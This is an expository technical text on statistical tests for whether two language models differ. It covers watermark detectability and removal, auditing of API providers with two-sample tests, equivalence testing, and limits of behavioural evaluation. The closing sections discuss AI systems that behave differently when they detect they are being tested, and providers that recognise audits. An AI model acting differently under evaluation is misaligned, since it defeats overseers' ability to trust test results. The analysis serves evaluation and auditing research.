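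Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. If a model always answers a question with "Paris", the watermarked model must do the same, so its answer can't carry a signal. A response worth 10 bits occurs about once in 1,024 attempts, so someone could repeat the prompt often enough to notice if the watermark changed how common it was. Christ and colleagues prove that if a watermark marks more than a negligible share of responses worth at most t bits, anyone can detect it with an amount of work that grows exponentially with t.

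High average entropy isn't enough either. Suppose a model returns an empty answer 99% of the time and a very long random string otherwise. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, but only about 1% of its responses can carry an undetectable watermark.

Later schemes hide an error-correcting code in the text. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), errors enter the code where the model has no choice of token, and the proof limits their number when the text has enough entropy. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a way to embed such a code by choosing between two candidate tokens. A function assigns each token a 0 or a 1, and if the candidates' bits differ, the procedure picks the token whose bit matches the next bit of the code. A random bit would pick either candidate with probability one half, so the choice doesn't change the distribution of the tokens.

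Editing the text can also prevent the key holder from detecting the watermark. One version of Christ and colleagues' scheme can detect it in an unaltered excerpt with enough entropy. But they prove that a user with sufficiently detailed access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark, using a number of queries proportional to the text's length.

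## Testing whether two language models give the same outputs

A company that pays for a language model usually sends prompts and receives replies through an application programming interface (API), and can't see which model wrote the replies. The provider could save money by quantizing the advertised model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or by running a cheaper model instead. A detector of AI-written text can't reveal either change, because the replies are AI-written in every case.

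If the model's weights are public, the customer can run a trusted copy, send the same prompts to the copy and the API, and test whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. This is a two-sample test, and its null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. The customer summarises the samples in one number, such as a classifier's accuracy, and calculates the p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis is true. The customer rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, usually 5%. That level limits the rate of false alarms. The power of the test is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the distributions differ in some particular way.

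### Training a classifier on the two samples

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse a test with five steps:

1. Label every reply from the trusted copy 0 and every reply from the API 1.
2. Shuffle the replies and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
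5. Calculate how often pure guessing would give an accuracy at least that high.

If the distributions are identical, a reply carries no information about its label, so the classifier labels each reply correctly with probability one half. With 200 held-out replies, the number of correct answers averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. The classifier needs at least 113 correct answers, or 56.5%, for a significant result at the 5% level. As with linear probes, accuracy on the training set would not show whether the distributions differ.

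Suppose that the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + g and that there are n held-out replies. At the 5% level, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximation for the power is

Φ((g√n − 0.82) / √(0.25 − g²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the true accuracy is 54% and n is 200, the power is only about 30%. Raising it to 80% takes about 960 held-out replies.

The customer can't reuse the training replies for testing. A more flexible classifier may find subtler differences, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer replies for the held-out set.

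### Comparing average features

A customer can avoid training a classifier by choosing features in advance. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), as defined here, is the squared distance between the average features of two distributions. It depends only on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two replies are:

MMD = average similarity within the first source + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the sources.

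This is the expansion (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, with average feature vectors in place of a and b. The estimate is positive if replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that a simple kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, worked well for language models. Suppose the trusted copy writes "the red car" and "the red bus", and the API writes "a blue car" and "a blue bus". The two replies within each source match in two positions. Of the four pairs with one reply from each source, two match in one position and two in none, an average of 0.5. The estimated MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

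A permutation test checks whether 3 is unusually large. If both sources have the same distribution, the labels are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the replies into two equal groups was equally likely. These four replies can be divided into pairs in three ways, which give estimates of 3, 0 and −3. The observed value is the largest of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. This is the smallest p-value possible with two replies from each source, so a sample of that size can never give a significant result. With ten replies from each source there are 92,378 divisions, and the test would normally use a random sample of them.

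The permutation test needs no further replies. A customer with a trusted copy can instead generate many pairs of samples from the copy alone and see how large the MMD gets by chance. Gao and colleagues mostly used this second method because it can have more power.

Their kernel also cannot detect differences that follow the exclusive-or pattern. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. The models never give the same answer, but in both of them each position contains "yes" half the time, so the average features are equal and the MMD is exactly 0.

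Other kernels give an MMD of 0 only if the distributions are identical. One of them scores 1 if two replies match exactly and 0 otherwise. But a customer with a few hundred long replies may never see the same reply twice, and then there are no matches to count. Gao and colleagues accepted that their kernel can give an MMD of 0 for different distributions in exchange for more power on small samples.

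### An audit of commercial services in 2024

Gao and colleagues first tested their method on alterations they had made themselves. They asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia in up to 50 tokens, and collected an average of 10 replies per passage from both the original model and an altered version. The test's median power was 77.4% across various forms of quantization and watermarking. The median hides large differences between models. This table shows how often the test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level:

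| Model | Unaltered | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 5% | 79% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5% | 8% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 6% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 6% | 6% | 12% | 43% |

The test rejected the 8-bit version of Gemma-2 no more often than the unaltered model, so a customer could not tell from a pass whether a provider had made that change. The test also had low power against 16-bit weights. Other two-sample tests could detect the 16-bit change almost every time with enough replies, while the power of the position-matching kernel rose slowly. This weakness may therefore matter in practice.

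Detecting a different model was easier. Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens so that they could test models with different vocabularies. The test always detected a swap except between some members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. It also detected further training more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when the model was trained on code and tested with prompts from Wikipedia.

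In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models from one of nine providers. Because providers may reasonably use 16-bit weights, an endpoint counted as different only if its replies differed significantly from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit model. This rule keeps false alarms rare but reduces the test's power to detect real differences. The researchers repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected it. They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, and each audit cost less than $1.

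A failed test is evidence that an endpoint's outputs differ from the original model's, but it is not evidence of fraud. The provider might have set the sampling temperature wrongly, for instance, which changes how varied the replies are. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and their replies seemed less varied than the original model's. Measured by MMD, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. MMD predicted quality only moderately well. On coding problems, differences in MMD explained about 39% of the variation in differences in accuracy. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses the connection and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

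### Mixed replies and honest variation

A dishonest provider could send only some requests to the cheaper model. If it replaces a random share q of the replies, the total variation distance between its output and the advertised model's is q times the distance between the two models, because the other replies still come from the advertised model. If the distance between the models is 0.5, the best possible classifier is right 75% of the time when the provider always substitutes, but only 52.5% of the time when it substitutes in one request out of ten. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, the number of held-out replies needed for 80% power rises from about 23 to about 2,500.

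The provider might also recognise an audit and answer it with the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers both tactics. A provider can easily notice the same 25 prompts being sent repeatedly, so Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt to the API only once and works with ordinary user requests (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025).

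For each prompt, the customer also generates many replies from the trusted copy, then uses the copy to score every reply, including the API's. At each position in a reply, the copy ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the API's reply scores above 37 of 100 trusted replies, its percentile is 0.37. When the models are identical, every percentile is equally likely, so over many prompts the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API's model tends to choose tokens that are less likely under the trusted copy, too many percentiles will be near 1.

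Zhu and colleagues found that their test had more power than MMD in every setting they tried, for the same number of API requests. These settings included the 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, which Gao and colleagues' test usually missed. But unless every possible reply has a different score, evenly spread percentiles don't prove that the models are identical. An average of log-ranks can give different replies the same score, so this test can miss some differences too.

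Honest providers also differ in software, hardware and numerical precision. Given enough replies, a sensitive enough test of exact equality would reject most of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore accepts a range of legitimate set-ups. It adjusts for an overall difference in temperature, counts the replies that are still unusually unlikely under the advertised model, and compares this count with those from legitimate set-ups. The method met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints and detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. Even if the 26 were a random sample of honest endpoints, up to about 11% of all honest endpoints might still fail the criterion.

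These tests require a trusted source of replies, which for a closed model has to be the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test to compare official APIs with shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official ones on questions from a mathematics competition and a science benchmark. The paper warns against treating its results as proof that any service is faithful, since the test covers only the samples evaluated.

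### Why passing a test is not proof

Suppose that a customer's classifier gets 108 of 200 held-out replies right, which is 54%. Guessing would do at least this well about 14% of the time, so the result isn't significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the classifier's true accuracy is

0.54 ± 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200),

or about 47% to 61%. The data are consistent with a classifier that only guesses. They are also consistent with one that is right 61% of the time, which would be possible only if the TV between the models were at least 0.22. The customer has learned very little, and it would be a mistake to report that the models are indistinguishable.

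Another classifier might also do much better on the same outputs. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the classifiers trained on examples to separate photographs from generated images were right more than 98% of the time. The paper describes such generated images as often indistinguishable from real ones to the human eye, but the human judgments it reports are comparisons between pairs of generators. When the two generators were of similar quality, people did no better than guessing, while classifiers could easily tell them apart.

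Accuracy depended heavily on the classifier, and also on the amount of training data. For one generator of small images, a standard network, ConvNeXt-T, reached 98.43%, while a linear classifier using features from a network trained for another purpose reached only 64.83% on images from the same two sources. In a harder task with four sources, doubling the training images from 5,000 to 10,000 per source raised one classifier's accuracy from 88% to 93%. A researcher who had tried only the weaker classifier, or had stopped collecting data early, would have underestimated how different the sources were.

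You et al. also ran a control in which both classes came from the same generator. Six classifiers had accuracies between 50.14% and 50.83%. If each control had 20,000 held-out images, as their other comparisons for these generators appear to have had, 50.83% is significantly above chance, with a p-value of about 0.01. Since the two distributions were identical by design, the excess must come from chance or a flaw in the procedure. For example, they may have used the held-out images to choose the best version of each classifier, which would raise its measured accuracy slightly.

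### Showing that a difference is small

The usual test assumes that there is no difference, so a customer who collects too little data is likely to keep that assumption. An equivalence test instead assumes that the models differ by more than a chosen margin, and the customer needs enough data to reject that. Drug regulators use equivalence tests to decide whether a generic drug is close enough to the original.

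The customer first fixes a margin around 50%, for example two percentage points. The null hypothesis is now that the classifier's true accuracy is at most 48% or at least 52%. The customer tests each possibility separately at the 5% level, and concludes that the accuracy lies between the two limits only after rejecting both. Running two tests doesn't raise the error rate above 5%, because the true accuracy can't be too low and too high at once.

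The required sample size follows from the standard error of the measured accuracy, which is about 0.5/√n for n held-out replies. To reject both possibilities, the measured accuracy must be at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the measured accuracy falls within 1.645 standard errors of 50% nine times out of ten. For a power of 90%, the margin therefore has to equal 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard errors:

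0.02 = 3.29 × 0.5/√n, so n ≈ 6,800.

With this many held-out replies, the customer can claim equivalence if the measured accuracy is between 49% and 51%. If the true accuracy is 51%, which is still inside the margin, the test needs about 21,400 replies to reach the same power. Narrowing the margin from two points to one would require four times the original 6,800 replies.

A result can be significantly different from chance and still pass an equivalence test. With 20,000 held-out images, a measured accuracy of 50.83% is more than 1.645 standard errors above 50% and more than 1.645 standard errors below 52%, so the classifier does better than guessing, but by less than two points. A customer who accepts honest variation between providers usually cares about the size of the difference.

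A test can include a tolerance and still assume equivalence unless the data show otherwise. In *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, Chen and Lei (2026) test whether a classifier's predicted probabilities match real labels. They draw artificial labels from the predicted probabilities, train a second classifier to tell them from the real ones, and measure its AUROC. Their null hypothesis is that the difference is within the tolerance. Rejecting it shows that the difference exceeds the tolerance, but failing to reject it doesn't prove that the difference is within the tolerance, just as failing to reject the null in an ordinary test doesn't prove that there is no difference.

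### The cost of ruling out every classifier

The equivalence test covers only the classifier that the customer trained. To show that no classifier can be right more than 52% of the time, the customer would have to show that the total variation distance between the models' output distributions is at most 0.04.

In 2011, Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved that estimating TV between two unknown distributions to a fixed accuracy takes, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional to n/log n, where n is now the number of possible outputs. The number of samples therefore grows almost as fast as n. Later authors worked out how it depends on the required accuracy. For one-token replies from a vocabulary of 128,000, n/log n is about 11,000, which must then be multiplied by a constant that depends on the required accuracy. For 50-token replies, n is about 10^255, and no customer could collect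 enough samples.

To see why, suppose there are a million possible replies, and the advertised model chooses at random from an unknown half of them. The API's model chooses at random either from the same half, so that TV is 0, or from the other half, so that TV is 1. A customer who collects 100 replies from each model will almost always see 200 different replies in both cases. Even when the models are identical, the chance that any reply appears in both samples is only about 2%. Harder examples raise the number of replies needed to n/log n.

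If the models are exactly identical, a test that needs fewer samples, growing as n^(2/3), can support a bound on TV. But that test may reject a provider whose outputs differ slightly for harmless reasons. Allowing for such differences raises the worst-case number of samples back to n/log n.

Real language models give most of their probability to a tiny share of the possible strings, so the worst case may be far too pessimistic. A customer who relies on this has to justify an assumption about the distributions, and the resulting bound is guaranteed only if that assumption holds. The tester's computing power can matter as well as the amount of data, as it does for detecting Christ and colleagues' watermark without the key.

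### Differences that appear only on rare inputs

All of these tests average over the prompts that the customer sends. Suppose that the API's model matches the advertised one except on one prompt in 10,000. If the customer sends 1,000 random prompts, the probability that at least one of them reveals the difference is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Raising this to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. Conversely, a customer who sends 30,000 random prompts and finds no difference can say with 95% confidence that differences affect fewer than about one in 10,000 prompts of that kind. In general, if m random prompts show no difference, the 95% upper limit on the rate of differences is about 3/m.

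Even this assumes that one reply is enough to recognise a difference. If the model's replies to the rare prompts differ only slightly, the customer may need to encounter many of those prompts before noticing the difference.

Rare inputs in testing may be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on very few snowy roads and sold to someone who drives in snow every day. He proves a limit on how well an evaluator can estimate the risk in use from random tests. Let ε be the share of test inputs on which a safe and an unsafe model behave differently, and δ the share of such inputs in use. Every outcome has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the extra average loss on those inputs. The unsafe model's risk in use is then higher than the safe model's by at least δL. After m random tests, the evaluator's expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

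(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Statisticians call the method of proof the two-point method, because it needs only two possible models:

1. In a single test, the models can give different results only on the rare inputs, so the TV between their results is at most ε.
2. For m independent tests, the overlap between the two sets of results, 1 − TV, is therefore at least (1 − ε)^m.
3. Suppose that a fair coin decides which model the evaluator receives. Any rule for deciding which one it is must be wrong with probability at least half the overlap, or (1 − ε)^m/2.
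4. Read any risk estimate above the midpoint between the two true risks as a verdict that the model is unsafe, and any other as a verdict that it is safe. Whenever the verdict is wrong, the estimate is off by at least half the gap, or δL/2.

The bound is the probability of a wrong verdict multiplied by the smallest possible error. It is an average over the coin flip, so the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least this large.

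Suppose the rare inputs make up one test in 10,000 (ε) but 10% of inputs in use (δ), and that the unsafe model always fails on them, with a loss of 1 (L), while the safe model never does. After 1,000 tests (m), the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. The bound could be twice as large, because the distances from any estimate to the two models' true risks add up to at least δL. Applying this to results that both models could produce gives a bound of (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m. With no tests, an evaluator who always gives the midpoint of the two risks as the estimate has exactly this error.

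The result depends on the test prompts being drawn differently from the requests the model gets in use. If a customer draws test prompts at random from its own real requests, then δ equals ε. In the example, the bound then falls below 0.00003, because a difference that rare adds little to the average loss. The difference could still matter if a single failure would be a disaster, since the average loss can be small even when the worst outcome is severe.

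Srivastava also considers evaluators who choose each test based on earlier results. For them he proves a bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε), which has ε where the other bound has δ. With the same numbers, this bound is about 0.00002. The result shows that choosing tests cleverly can't always find the rare inputs, but it doesn't show that the evaluator's estimate of the average risk will be far off.

He proposes examining the model's internal activations as a remedy, and calculates how many inputs this would take. In his analysis, however, the evaluator who examines activations also receives inputs from actual use and observes the losses on them. Averaging those losses over about 740 inputs is enough to estimate the risk within 0.05 with 95% confidence, while his formula requires more than 60,000 inputs for a detector that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input. The gain over black-box testing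 in this theorem comes from access to real inputs, so the theorem isn't evidence that examining activations helps.

A provider could attach a cryptographic proof to every reply, showing that the advertised model computed it. This would cover rare replies without anyone having to find them first. Such proofs need the provider's cooperation and a great deal of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier.

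### Models that behave identically in every test

In the limiting case, the difference never occurs in testing, so ε is 0 and Srivastava's bound is δL/4 however many tests the evaluator runs. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a more general theorem about this case. The theorem concerns alignment, meaning whether a system follows the intended goals or rules in every situation, not only during tests. Both papers are single-author preprints whose main proofs are short enough to check by hand.

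The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes the system only in a finite set of possible interactions.
2. The system may respond to clues about whether someone is evaluating it.
3. There are two hypotheses about the system that predict the same behaviour in every interaction the evaluator observes, but different behaviour elsewhere.

It concludes that no test of behaviour in those interactions can tell which hypothesis is true. The proof is that identical behaviour gives every possible set of results the same probability under both hypotheses, so any rule based on the results has an advantage of 0.

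The third assumption already contains almost all of the conclusion, and the argument is the same as for an evaluator who sees only a log. The proof doesn't need the assumption about clues, so it also applies to a system that cannot detect testing and happens to fail on an untested prompt.

Clues would matter if a system behaved differently in the same conversation depending on whether it was being tested. Even testing every possible conversation would then not help. The proof extends easily to this case, but the theorem as stated covers only hypotheses that differ on untested conversations.

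The assumption is easy to satisfy in theory, because one can always describe a system that matches another on a finite list of interactions and differs elsewhere. The theorem doesn't show whether training produces such systems, or how often. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about honesty left the same question open. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that his result isn't a universal impossibility theorem, and that further constraints on how systems generalise could rule out some of the hypotheses. He also says that behavioural tests remain useful for finding failures and measuring how a system behaves under test conditions.

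The paper also shows that a system can behave differently in tests and in use only to the extent that its observations differ. Santos-Grueiro expresses this with mutual information, a measure of how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. The same reasoning gives a simpler bound in terms of TV. If test and use are equally likely and the best possible guess from the observations is right 55% of the time, the TV between the observations is 0.1, so the probability of any action can differ between test and use by at most 10 percentage points. A harmful action with a probability of 1% in tests could still have a probability of 11% in use. An evaluator can lower this limit by making tests more like real use.
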